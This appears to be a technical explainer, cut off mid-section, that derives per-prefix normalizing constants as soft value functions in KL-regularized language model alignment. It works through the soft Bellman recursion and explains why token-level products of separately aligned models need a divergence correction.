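# Per-prefix normalizing constants as soft value functions in KL-regularized language model alignment

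## Language models, rewards and the KL penalty

Developers usually adjust a language model after its main training so that its responses score higher on some reward, such as human approval or the correctness of a final answer. KL-regularized alignment adds a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. An exact formula gives the probability that the ideal model would assign to each complete response. However, language models write responses one small piece at a time, and turning the formula into a procedure that does this is not straightforward.

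### From logits to complete responses

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

π(a | s) = exp(h(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(h(s,b))

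Here h(s,a) is the logit of token a, and s is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the response tokens generated so far. A sampler draws a token a from these probabilities and appends it to the prefix. The model then computes new logits for the longer prefix sa. Generation stops at a special end-of-sequence token or at a length limit. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels between numerator and denominator.

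The logarithm of the softmax denominator, log Σ_b exp(h_b), is called log-sum-exp. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 1, 2 and 3, the exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. They sum to 30.19, so the softmax probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and log-sum-exp is 3.41. This is slightly above the largest logit because the largest term dominates the sum, so log-sum-exp behaves like a smooth version of the maximum. A scale factor β controls the smoothness. With β = 0.1, β log Σ_b exp(h_b/β) is 3.000005 for the same logits.

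The probability of a complete response y to a prompt x follows from the chain rule of probability. One multiplies the probability of the first token given the prompt by that of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end:

π(y | x) = Π_t π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The chain rule multiplies next-token probabilities, so a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, also use the chain rule in the other direction. Given any distribution over complete responses, the probability of next token a after prefix s is the total probability of all responses that begin with sa, divided by the total for all responses that begin with s. Every distribution over responses, including the ideal aligned one, therefore has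 an exact token-by-token form, but the sums are difficult to compute.

### The penalized objective and its solution

Alignment starts from a reference model π_ref, usually the model after fine-tuning on example responses. A reward r(x,y) assigns one number to a complete response. It may come from a reward model fitted to human comparisons or from a program that checks answers. Partial responses normally get no score of their own. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the reward is given at the end of the response and the KL penalty accumulates over the tokens.

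Maximizing the reward alone tends to go badly, partly because a learned reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives this as one reason for the KL penalty; the other is to stop the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists what over-optimized models produce, including repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely wrong.

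The KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, since swapping q and p generally changes the result. Alignment puts the aligned model first, so the penalty is heavy wherever that model gives substantial probability to text that is improbable under the reference model. For a prompt x, the objective is then to choose the distribution π that maximizes

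J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The coefficient β > 0 sets the penalty's strength, and a smaller β lets the reward move the model further. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarization task.

This problem has a closed-form solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β )

The constant Z(x) is the prompt partition function, and its job is to make the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Substitute this for the reward in J(π). The terms in π_ref cancel, and what remains is

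J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) )

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives nearly the same argument, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that it requires no calculus, only the non-negativity of KL. The last equation also shows that the maximum value of the objective is β log Z(x), and that any other model falls short of it by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

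Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards 1, 2 and 3 as before, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The optimal probabilities are again 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Their expected reward is 2.58 and their KL penalty is 0.27, so the objective is 2.31. This matches β log Z(x), since Z(x) = 30.19/3 = 10.06 and log 10.06 = 2.31. At this β, always giving the best response would score 1.90, which is worse than the 2.00 from leaving the reference model unchanged. The best response has a reward of 3, but always giving it incurs a KL penalty of log 3, or 1.10.

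In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so a response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the same formula as a generalized Bayesian update, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. Dymetman traces the exponential form through statistical physics and through work on control theory in the 2000s, and concludes that researchers working on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

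Computing π* directly, without training, is hard because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses of exactly 100 tokens. Blondel and colleagues put the complexity of an exact computation on the order of V^T, for vocabulary size V and maximum length T. Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so it can be estimated by sampling, but the estimate can be poor when β is small. At β = 0.1, a response whose reward is one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much, so a few rare responses can make up most of the average, and a modest sample will probably miss them. Some uses of the formula don't require Z(x). It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two of those responses are compared, and Rafailov and colleagues built their preference-training method on that cancellation.

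In practice, training only approximates π*, and developers sometimes optimize a different objective. The KL term runs over too many sequences to compute exactly, so developers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that the way GRPO, a popular training algorithm, puts this estimate into the loss produces biased gradients, so the algorithm does not optimize the intended objective. Lambert's book describes the KL penalty as standard in most training on human feedback as of 2026, but his lecture names recent systems for reasoning and tool use, including GLM-5 and the Kimi series from K2 to K3, whose training recipes have no KL penalty to a reference model. Without the penalty, β = 0 and the closed form does not apply. The closed form describes the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, and how well it describes a given trained model is an empirical question.

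### Several rewards at once

People want different things from a model, and the same person may want more caution in one setting and more brevity in another. Write the combined reward as r_w = Σ_i w_i r_i, with non-negative weights w_i that sum to one. Training a new model for every choice of weights would be expensive. The closed form suggests a shortcut. Suppose that for each reward r_i someone has already trained the optimal model π_i, always with the same reference model and the same β. Raise each model's probability for a complete response to the power of its weight and multiply:

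Π_i π_i(y|x)^{w_i} = π_ref(y|x)^{Σ_i w_i} exp( Σ_i w_i r_i(x,y)/β ) / Π_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}

Since the weights sum to one, the reference model appears with exponent one. The constants Z_i(x) do not depend on y, so normalization absorbs them. The resulting distribution over complete responses is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp( r_w(x,y)/β ), which is the sequence-level optimum for the combined reward. It comes from the existing models, without further training or access to the rewards.

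If the models had different penalty strengths β_i, the product would still be optimal, but with the exponent Σ_i w_i r_i/β_i, so the effective weights would differ from those the user chose. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) proves the product formula under the same assumptions and notes that it can miss the optimum when the individual models are only approximately optimal.

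Even with perfect models, the product needs a normalizer of its own, a sum over all complete responses, and that is as far out of reach as Z(x). Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call computing it "nearly impossible" and move to single tokens instead, choosing at each step the token with the highest weighted product of probabilities. They expect the change to cost little performance. The sampling version of this rule is the token-level product:

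q(a | s) = Π_i π_i(a|s)^{w_i} / z(s), where z(s) = Σ_a Π_i π_i(a|s)^{w_i}

The token normalizer z(s) is a sum over the vocabulary only, so it takes little compute. An implementation takes the weighted sum of the models' logits and applies the softmax, but it must run every model at every step.

The practice is widespread. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, observe that most methods for combining language models work on next-token distributions, and *Merge and Guide* (2025) describes existing decoding methods for multiple objectives as combinations of expert models' logits. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) applies the rule to an aligned model and its reference model. Weighting the two by λ and 1 − λ approximates training with penalty strength β/λ, so a user can try different strengths without retraining. The paper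 calls its sampler a "per-token approximation". *MATO* (2026) multiplies weighted next-token probabilities from a single base model under several prompts.

### Where the two products part

Multiplying the token-level probabilities q along a whole response gives a fraction whose numerator is exactly the sequence-level product and whose denominator is the product of z(s) over the prefixes of the response. This denominator can differ between responses, whereas a proper normalizer has to be the same for all of them. The token normalizer z(s) equals one at a prefix where the models agree about the next token and is less than one where they disagree, so dividing by it inflates the probabilities of the responses along which the models disagree most.

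In an example from Kurennoy and colleagues, two equally weighted models write two-token responses. The first token is A or B, and both models give A probability 3/8 and B probability 5/8. After A, both give C and D equal probability as the second token. After B, one model gives C probability 0.9 and the other gives D probability 0.9. Over complete responses, AC and AD each have probability 0.1875 under both models. BC has probability 0.5625 under one model and 0.0625 under the other, and the square root of their product is also 0.1875. The same holds for BD, with the models swapped. The sequence-level product therefore gives each of the four responses probability 1/4, so a response begins with B half the time. Under the token-level product, a response begins with B 5/8 of the time, because the models' first-token probabilities agree and don't reflect their disagreement about what follows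 B.

The same thing happens with real text. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and scored 200 completions under both the sequence-level and the token-level product. The token-level product put relatively too much probability on "a great guy" and too little on "Carl Sagan", because a generic opening such as "a" is a likely next token under either prompt. The correlation with the probabilities that GPT-2 gives the same completions after "My favorite physicist and author is" was 0.958 for the sequence-level product and 0.090 for the token-level one. The two distributions came from prompts and not from rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap is for models that share a reference and a KL penalty.

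In the two-token example, the sampler applied a formula that holds for complete responses one token at a time, so it missed the effect of the second token on the choice of the first. An exact correction has to sum over everything that could follow each candidate token, which requires a normalizing constant at every prefix as well as at the prompt.

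## How each prefix's normalizing constant becomes a soft value

The chain rule gives the next-token probabilities of π* as ratios of sums over complete responses. Each sum contains the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of a prefix. This average is the prefix's normalizing constant, and β times its logarithm is the prefix's soft value.

### Summing over continuations

Split a complete response into a prefix s and a continuation z. The reference model's probability for the response is then the probability of reaching s times the probability of continuing with z. Let π(s|x) stand for the probability that a response to x begins with the tokens in s. Summing the closed form over all continuations gives

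π*(s|x) = Σ_z π_ref(s|x) π_ref(z|s) exp( r(sz)/β ) / Z(x) = π_ref(s|x) Z(s) / Z(x)

where

Z(s) = Σ_z π_ref(z|s) exp( r(sz)/β ) = E_ref[ exp(r/β) | s ]

This Z(s) is the prefix partition function. Samples from the reference model can estimate it, as they can Z(x). The sum for the longer prefix sa has the same form. Dividing it by the sum for s cancels Z(x) and leaves

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) Z(sa) / Z(s)

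The optimal model therefore raises the probability of a token exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher after that token than before it. Define the soft value V(s) = β log Z(s). Taking logarithms gives

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = V(sa) − V(s)

A complete response y has no continuations left to average over, so V(y) = r(y). In *Soft Policy Optimization*, Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula from the sum and product rules of probability. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) proves it for the case where the reference is an older checkpoint of the model being trained.

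For example, let β = 1 and suppose each response has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is c or d, and the reference model gives each option probability 1/2. For model 1's reward, exp(r) is 9 for Ac, 1 for Ad and 4 for both responses that start with B. Then Z(A) = (9 + 1)/2 = 5, Z(B) = 4 and Z(x) = (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. Model 1 picks A with probability ½ × 5/4.5 = 5/9. After A it picks c with probability ½ × 9/5 = 0.9, and after B it picks c and d with probability 1/2 each. The soft values are the logarithms of the normalizing constants, so V(x) = 1.504, V(A) = 1.609 and V(B) = 1.386.

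The rewards are 2.197 for Ac, 0 for Ad and 1.386 for the other two responses. If the reference model finishes the response, the mean reward is 1.099 after A and 1.386 after B. Model 1 still favors A because it will follow A with c nine times out of ten.

Adding up the log-ratios along a response makes the intermediate values cancel:

β Σ_t log( π*(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ) = r(y) − V(x)

Here s_t is the prefix before token y_t. For Ac the two terms are 0.105 and 0.588, and they sum to 2.197 − 1.504 = 0.693. For Ad they are 0.105 and −1.609. The token A gets the same small credit in both responses, and all the negative credit for the bad outcome goes to d. The formula divides a reward that arrives only at the end among the individual tokens. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) lists the identity as a standard result and cautions that a terminal reward doesn't by itself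 determine how to divide credit among tokens. The division here also depends on β and the reference model. With the same rewards and β = 4, the credit for token A would be −0.070.

### The soft Bellman recursion

To continue from s, the reference model first draws a token a and then continues from sa. The average over continuations of s is therefore an average of averages:

Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) Z(sa)

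In terms of values this becomes

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( V(sa)/β )

The equation for V is a Bellman equation, which in reinforcement learning expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Here the states are prefixes and the actions are tokens. The usual Bellman equation for an optimal agent takes the maximum over actions, but this one uses a weighted log-sum-exp instead, which is why V is a "soft" value. One solves the equation backward, starting from complete responses, whose values are their rewards.

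Some tasks give a reward r(s,a) to each token, and the reward of the response is the sum. Rewards that the response earned before s multiply Z(s) and every Z(sa) by the same factor, so they have no influence on the next token. It is convenient to let V(s) count only the rewards still to come. With V = 0 after the end-of-sequence token, the equations are

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(sa)

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s,a)/β )

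π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β )

Q is the soft Q-value and Q − V is the soft advantage. A reward on the complete response is the special case in which the last token receives the entire reward, so Q(s,a) = V(sa) for every earlier token, as before.

Moving reward between tokens changes V without changing the model. In the example, if the token A earned 1 immediately and the next token earned 1 less, V(A) would fall from 1.609 to 0.609, but Q(x,A) would still be 1 + 0.609 = 1.609. The soft advantages stay the same because they equal β times the log-ratios of π*, and π* depends only on the total reward of each response. A statement about a prefix's soft value, unlike one about soft advantages, must therefore specify which tokens earn the reward.

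### The best obtainable score

Nothing so far shows that V deserves to be called a value. The proof reuses the argument for complete responses, with s in the place of the prompt. Let any model π write the continuation, and score it by its expected reward minus its KL penalty from s onward:

J_s(π) = E_π[ r | s ] − β KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) )

Adding up the log-ratios from s to the end gives r(sz) = V(s) + β log( π*(z|s)/π_ref(z|s) ), and the same substitution as before leaves

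J_s(π) = V(s) − β KL( π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) )

V(s) is therefore the highest score that any model can reach from s, and only π* reaches it. The KL divergence between two distributions over continuations equals the expected sum of their next-token KL divergences, so the score is the same whether the penalty is applied token by token or to the whole continuation. The score also doesn't depend on which model generated the prefix. In the example, model 1's expected reward after A is 0.9 × 2.197 = 1.978, and subtracting its KL penalty of 0.368 gives V(A) = 1.609.

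Two bounds follow. The reference model is one of the candidates and pays no KL cost, so V(s) is at least the reference model's mean reward from s. An average of exp(r/β) can't exceed its largest term, so V(s) is at most the highest reward among the continuations that the reference model can produce. Both gaps have a useful form. Setting π = π_ref in the last equation gives the result that Zhang uses to replace the normalizer:

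V(s) = E_ref[ r | s ] + β KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) )

A model that always gives the highest-reward continuation incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/p), where p is the probability the reference model gives that continuation. V(s) is therefore below the maximum reward by at most β log(1/p). As β goes to zero, V(s) tends to the maximum reward. As β grows, V(s) tends to the mean reward, with a leading correction equal to the variance of the reward divided by 2β.

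The table keeps the rewards of the example and varies β.

| β | V(A) | V(B) | Optimal probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.099 | 1.386 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1.248 | 1.386 | 0.491 |
| 2 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.609 | 1.386 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 1.857 | 1.386 | 0.719 |
| 0.1 | 2.128 | 1.386 | 0.999 |
| near zero | 2.197 | 1.386 | 1.000 |

V(B) is the same for every β because both responses after B have the same reward. V(A) equals V(B) at β = 2 and exceeds it when β is smaller. In this example, β therefore determines the direction in which the aligned model moves from the reference, as well as how far it moves. Above 2, the optimal model makes A slightly less likely than the reference does, because the KL penalty for steering toward c afterward would be too large.

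For the same reason, neither the mean nor the maximum reward can replace the soft value. At β = 1, weighting the first tokens by the exponential of the mean reward would give A a probability of 3/7, or 0.43, and using the maximum instead would give 9/13, or 0.69. The correct probability is 0.56. The mean is the right value for a model that makes one improved choice and then returns to the reference, while the maximum omits the KL penalty for later tokens. Zhang distinguishes these targets because his main token-level method deliberately uses the mean-based one, which can be estimated from finished responses without a separate value model. That method's next-token distributions generally don't multiply to the sequence-level optimum.

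V(s) is especially easy to interpret when the reward only marks a response as right or wrong. Cohen and colleagues score a program 0 if it passes all tests and −1 if it doesn't. When β is small, exp(r/β) is 1 for a success and almost 0 for a failure, so Z(s) is close to the probability that the reference model succeeds from s. If that probability is 1 percent and β = 0.1, V(s) is about −0.46, between the mean reward of −0.99 and the maximum of 0. Cohen and colleagues also interpret exp(r/β) as the probability of an invented event, "success", given the complete response. Z(s) is then the probability of success given s, π* is the reference model conditioned on success, and the soft advantage of a token is β times the change it makes in the log-probability of success.

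### Three constants that are easy to confuse

The prompt partition function Z(x) is Z(s) evaluated at the prompt, and it cancels when comparing responses to that prompt. At a later prefix s, Z(s) cancels only when comparing possible next tokens after s. The values Z(sa) for different next tokens a do not cancel, and an exact sampler needs them.

The softmax denominator of a model's raw logits, Σ_b exp(h(s,b)), need not equal the prefix's normalizing constant, even though it is easy to compute and its logarithm is a log-sum-exp, like a soft value. Adding a constant to all the logits at a prefix changes the denominator but not the probabilities, and the constant can differ from prefix to prefix. At the prompt in the example, logits of log 5 and log 4 give model 1's probabilities with a denominator of 9, and logits of log(5/9) and log(4/9) give the same probabilities with a denominator of 1.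 Only the pair log 2.5 and log 2 gives them with a denominator of 4.5, which is Z(x). These three choices cannot be distinguished from the model's output probabilities.

In the third pair, each logit is log π_ref(a|s) + Q(s,a)/β, so the logarithm of the denominator is exactly V(s)/β. *Spectral Souping* (2026) describes the optimal logits as the reference model's logits plus the soft Q-values, which gives the right probabilities. But if those reference logits are raw, the logarithm of the new denominator is V(s)/β plus an arbitrary term, the logarithm of the reference model's own denominator.

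In *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018) looked for next-token scores that would reproduce a given distribution over sequences, and found that infinitely many sets of scores do. To single out one set, they required the score of the end-of-sequence token to equal the reward that this token earns. The recursion then determines all earlier scores. Standard next-token training imposes no such condition, so the log-sum-exp of a trained model's logits is not generally a soft value.

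Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt raises V(s) by c at every prefix and leaves the model unchanged. Rewards can therefore be shifted by one arbitrary constant per prompt, whereas raw logits can be shifted by a different constant at each prefix. The token normalizer z(s) from the multi-model product is a separate quantity that exists only when a sampler combines several models.

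### What follows from the chain rule alone

The derivation above needed optimization only to obtain the exponential form. Blondel and colleagues start from any distribution over responses that is proportional to the exponential of a sum of token rewards, with β = 1. Summing out the last token leaves an exponential that contains the log-sum-exp of that token's rewards. They add this term to the previous token's reward and repeat until they reach the prompt. This produces the soft Bellman recursion without maximizing anything. Their appendix adds a reference model, whose logits pass through the recursion unchanged and turn each log-sum-exp into an average weighted by π_ref.

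The recursion maps a table of token rewards r(s,a) to a table of logits q(s,a). Blondel and colleagues prove that the map is a bijection: each table of rewards gives exactly one table of logits, and the reverse. The inverse is

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − V_q(sa)

where V_q(sa) is the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next prefix, and the last token's reward equals its logit. Any table of logits is therefore the optimal one for some table of rewards, however the logits came about.

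The bijection is between tables of logits and tables of token rewards, not between models and response rewards, so many tables of logits can still describe the same model. Under the inverse map, adding c to all the logits at a prefix raises the reward of every token that can follow by c and lowers the reward of the token that led there by c. This divides the reward of each complete response differently among its tokens but leaves the total unchanged, except that a shift at the prompt adds c to the total for every response.

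Recovering token rewards from logits takes far less computation than the reverse. It requires one log-sum-exp per position along a response, so the work grows with vocabulary size times length. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about ten million terms, and a computer can process the positions in parallel. Going from rewards to logits requires working backward from all possible endings, which takes the same exponential amount of computation as calculating Z(x).

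Similar recursions take little computation in older sequence models because many histories share a value. In a model whose predictions depend only on the previous token, all histories ending in the same token share one value, and the computation is proportional to the length times the square of the vocabulary size. A language model's predictions can depend on the entire prefix, so its histories form a tree whose branches never rejoin. But because a response never returns to an earlier prefix, one backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation without discounting future rewards. General reinforcement learning problems can return to an earlier state, and the standard proof that their soft Bellman equation has a unique solution relies on discounting.

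If a next-token model fits samples from π* perfectly, its probabilities already contain the ratios Z(sa)/Z(s), so training can avoid computing them explicitly. Blondel and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction can in principle represent planning ahead. The result assumes a model that can represent any table of next-token probabilities, and they acknowledge that it ignores approximation and optimization errors. A real network has to use the text so far to infer a quantity that depends on all possible continuations. Blondel and colleagues also show that if the logits are within ε of the exact ones at every prefix, the KL divergence from the target is below 2Tε for responses of up to T tokens. With ε = 0.01 and T = 500, the bound is 10, which allows the two distributions to be very different, so it guarantees little for long responses. They also tested the equivalence on tiny models.

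By the same calculation, raising r(s,a) by a small amount raises the prompt's value V(x) by that amount times the probability that a response from the optimal model begins with sa. In the example, a small bonus δ for choosing B raises V(x) by about 4δ/9.

### Earlier forms in control and reinforcement learning

Control theorists used these equations before language model researchers did. In *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) trace the use of KL divergence in control to Kárný, who in 1996 treated control as matching one probability distribution to another. Kappen's path-integral control followed in 2005 and Todorov's linearly solvable problems in 2006.

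In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considered a system that moves at random between states without control. A controller may change the transition probabilities, but it incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled ones. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that without this cost, the controller would jump to the lowest-cost state. If v is the lowest expected total cost from a state, then exp(−v) is the state's "desirability". It equals exp(−cost of the state) times the average desirability of the next state under the uncontrolled dynamics. This equation is linear, unlike an ordinary Bellman equation, which has a minimum over actions. Todorov (2014) derives it in lecture slides by gathering the terms under the minimum into a single KL divergence, which is zero at the optimum. When the reference model replaces the uncontrolled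 dynamics and negative rewards replace the costs, the desirability becomes Z(s).

In Kappen's continuous-time version, the optimal cost obeys a nonlinear differential equation, which a logarithmic change of variable makes linear. As *Constrained stochastic optimal control with learned importance sampling* explains, this works if the penalty on control is low in the directions where the noise is strong. The optimal cost from a state then comes from an average over paths of the uncontrolled system, just as Z(s) is an average over the reference model's continuations.

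The assumption that a controller directly chooses the distribution of the next state is strong for a robot but holds exactly for plain text, because the prefix and the chosen token determine the next prefix. It can fail when a model calls tools with unpredictable outputs. Suppose β = 1 and the model's only option is to call a tool, which returns a result worth log 9 or 0 with equal probability. Taking the log of the average of exp(r) would give a value of log 5, or 1.609. The true value is the mean, 1.099, because the model has nothing to choose. Zhang therefore takes an ordinary average of V over the tool's outputs and uses the exponential average only for the model's own tokens. In the framework of Bhole and colleagues, taking an exponential average over outcomes the controller can't influence amounts to risk-seeking.

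Ziebart and colleagues used the maximum-entropy principle in 2008 to infer a reward from observed behavior, and Dai and colleagues cite Ziebart's 2010 thesis for the soft Bellman equations. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus to the reward and has no reference model. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) notes that KL control reduces to this problem when the reference distribution is uniform. The KL divergence from a uniform choice among N tokens is log N minus the entropy, so the two objectives differ by β log N per token. This difference is constant if all responses have the same length, but if lengths vary, a plain entropy bonus favors longer responses, and the objectives are equivalent only after subtracting β log N for every token.

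*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum et al., 2017) takes the logarithm of the optimal policy to derive an equation linking the values of two successive states to the probability of the action between them. Adding these equations along any sequence of actions gives a condition called path consistency. In the notation used here, for a reward on the complete response, the log-ratios of the tokens between two prefixes must sum to the difference of the prefixes' soft values divided by β. The condition holds for every path, regardless of which model produced it, so an algorithm can learn from old data or another model's data by penalizing violations.

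A year later, Dai and colleagues applied the equations to sequence prediction. They began with an existing training target for tasks such as translation, in which each output's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. They defined each token's reward as the increase in score from adding it, scoring each partial output as if it ended there. The next-token form of the target satisfies Ziebart's soft Bellman equations with no discount and with transitions that only append the next token. They could not feasibly solve the recursion exactly, so they trained a network to approximate Q. The two resulting algorithms outperformed their corresponding baselines on two benchmark datasets.

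## Why the values of separately aligned models do not add up

Soft values show where the token-level product goes wrong. Suppose each model π_i is optimal for its own reward r_i, with the same reference model and the same β. Its next-token probabilities are then π_i(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (V_i(sa) − V_i(s))/β ), where V_i is the soft value for r_i. With weights that sum to one, the weighted product of these probabilities is

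Π_i π_i(a|s)^{w_i} = π_ref(a|s) exp( Σ_i w_i (V_i(sa) − V_i(s))/β )

The optimal model for the combined reward r_w = Σ_i w_i r_i depends on V_w(sa), the soft value for that reward. The token-level product uses Σ_i w_i V_i(sa) instead, so it would be optimal if soft values added the way rewards do.

Methods that steer a model with separate value models can make the same substitution. *Merge and Guide* describes a standard approach in which several value models score the partial response and the decoder adds their scores, weighted by the user's preferences.

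Mean rewards under one fixed model add, because the expectation is linear in the reward: E_ref[r_w | s] = Σ_i w_i E_ref[r_i | s]. Soft values generally don't add, because a different model attains each one. Only π_1 attains V_1(s), and only π_2 attains V_2(s). *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Saxe, Earle and Rosman, 2016) points out the same problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. The maximum in the Bellman equation is nonlinear, so the value function for the sum of two rewards is not the sum of their value functions, and in general one has to solve the equation again. With a KL penalty the values still don't add, but the error from adding them has an exact formula.

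### The divergence correction

Rearranging the closed form for model i's continuations gives exp( r_i(sz)/β ) = Z_i(s) π_i(z|s) / π_ref(z|s). Raise this to the power w_i, multiply over the models, and average over the reference model's continuations. Because the weights sum to one, π_ref cancels:

Z_w(s) = Σ_z π_ref(z|s) Π_i exp( w_i r_i(sz)/β ) = Π_i Z_i(s)^{w_i} · Σ_z Π_i π_i(z|s)^{w_i}

Taking β times the logarithm of both sides gives

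V_w(s) = Σ_i w_i V_i(s) − C(s), where C(s) = −β log Σ_z Π_i π_i(z|s)^{w_i}

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) introduced C as the "divergence correction" for general control problems. The sum inside the logarithm measures the overlap between the models' continuations. It equals one if all the models assign the same probabilities to continuations of s, and is close to zero if the continuations that are likely under each model are very improbable under another.

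The overlap can't exceed one. This follows from Hölder's inequality, Σ_z Π_i f_i(z)^{w_i} ≤ Π_i ( Σ_z f_i(z) )^{w_i}, which holds for non-negative functions f_i and non-negative weights w_i that sum to one. Here each f_i is a probability distribution over continuations, so every factor on the right equals one. Hence C(s) ≥ 0, and the weighted sum of soft values is at least V_w(s). Equality holds only if all the models with positive weight have the same distribution over continuations, which means that their rewards differ only by constants on responses that begin with s. The same result follows from the convexity of log-sum-exp, because V(s) is a log-sum-exp of the rewards, weighted by π_ref, and a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function.

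For two models, C(s) is a multiple of a Rényi divergence, which generalizes the KL divergence by adding a parameter called the order. The divergence of order b between distributions p and q is

D_b(p ‖ q) = log( Σ_z p(z)^b q(z)^{1−b} ) / (b − 1)

It tends to KL(p ‖ q) as b approaches one. If model 1 has weight b and model 2 has weight 1 − b, then

C(s) = β (1 − b) D_b( π_1(·|s) ‖ π_2(·|s) )

The distributions here are over whole continuations, not next tokens. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* divides the Rényi divergence by a further factor of b, and with that scaling the correction is β b(1 − b) times the divergence. The factor b(1 − b) makes it easier to see that C(s) vanishes when either model has all the weight.

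### Why summed values are optimistic

The correction also has a meaning in terms of scores. A model π that writes the continuation from s scores V_i(s) − β KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_i(·|s) ) on reward i. Averaging over the rewards gives its score on the combined reward:

J_{w,s}(π) = Σ_i w_i V_i(s) − β Σ_i w_i KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_i(·|s) )

V_w(s) is the maximum of the left side, so C(s) is β times the smallest possible weighted sum of KL divergences from the models. The distribution that attains this minimum, and so best compromises between the models, is the normalized product of their distributions over continuations. The same characterization appears in the family of ensembles studied by Chan and colleagues.

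Hunt and colleagues call the use of summed values "compositional optimism". V_1(s) is the best score for the first reward if model 1 writes the rest of the response, and V_2(s) is the best score for the second if model 2 does. The weighted sum counts both endings, but a response has only one. Suppose one reward is higher for short answers and the other for detailed ones. An opening that could lead equally well to either has a high soft value for both rewards, even though no response that follows it is both short and detailed.

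The limit of small β makes this literal. Each soft value tends to the highest reward obtainable from s, so C(s) tends to

Σ_i w_i max_z r_i(sz) − max_z r_w(sz)

The first term uses the best ending for each reward separately, and the second uses a single ending for all of them. When β is large, the models stay close to the reference, and for two models C(s) is approximately w_1 w_2 Var_ref( r_1 − r_2 | s ) / (2β). The variance is over the reference model's continuations, so a difference between the rewards that is constant across continuations adds nothing to C(s).

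The score formula also gives a lower bound. Each existing model is a candidate for writing the continuation, so the best of their scores on the combined reward can't exceed V_w(s). Hunt and colleagues extend generalized policy improvement, which relies on a bound of this kind, to entropy-regularized problems. They describe it as pessimistic, since it values each action as if a single existing policy had to be followed afterwards. V_w(s) lies between this pessimistic value and the optimistic sum.

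### The exact next-token rule

Putting the corrected values at sa and at s into the formula for the optimal next-token probabilities gives

π_w(a|s) = Π_i π_i(a|s)^{w_i} exp( −C(sa)/β ) / exp( −C(s)/β )

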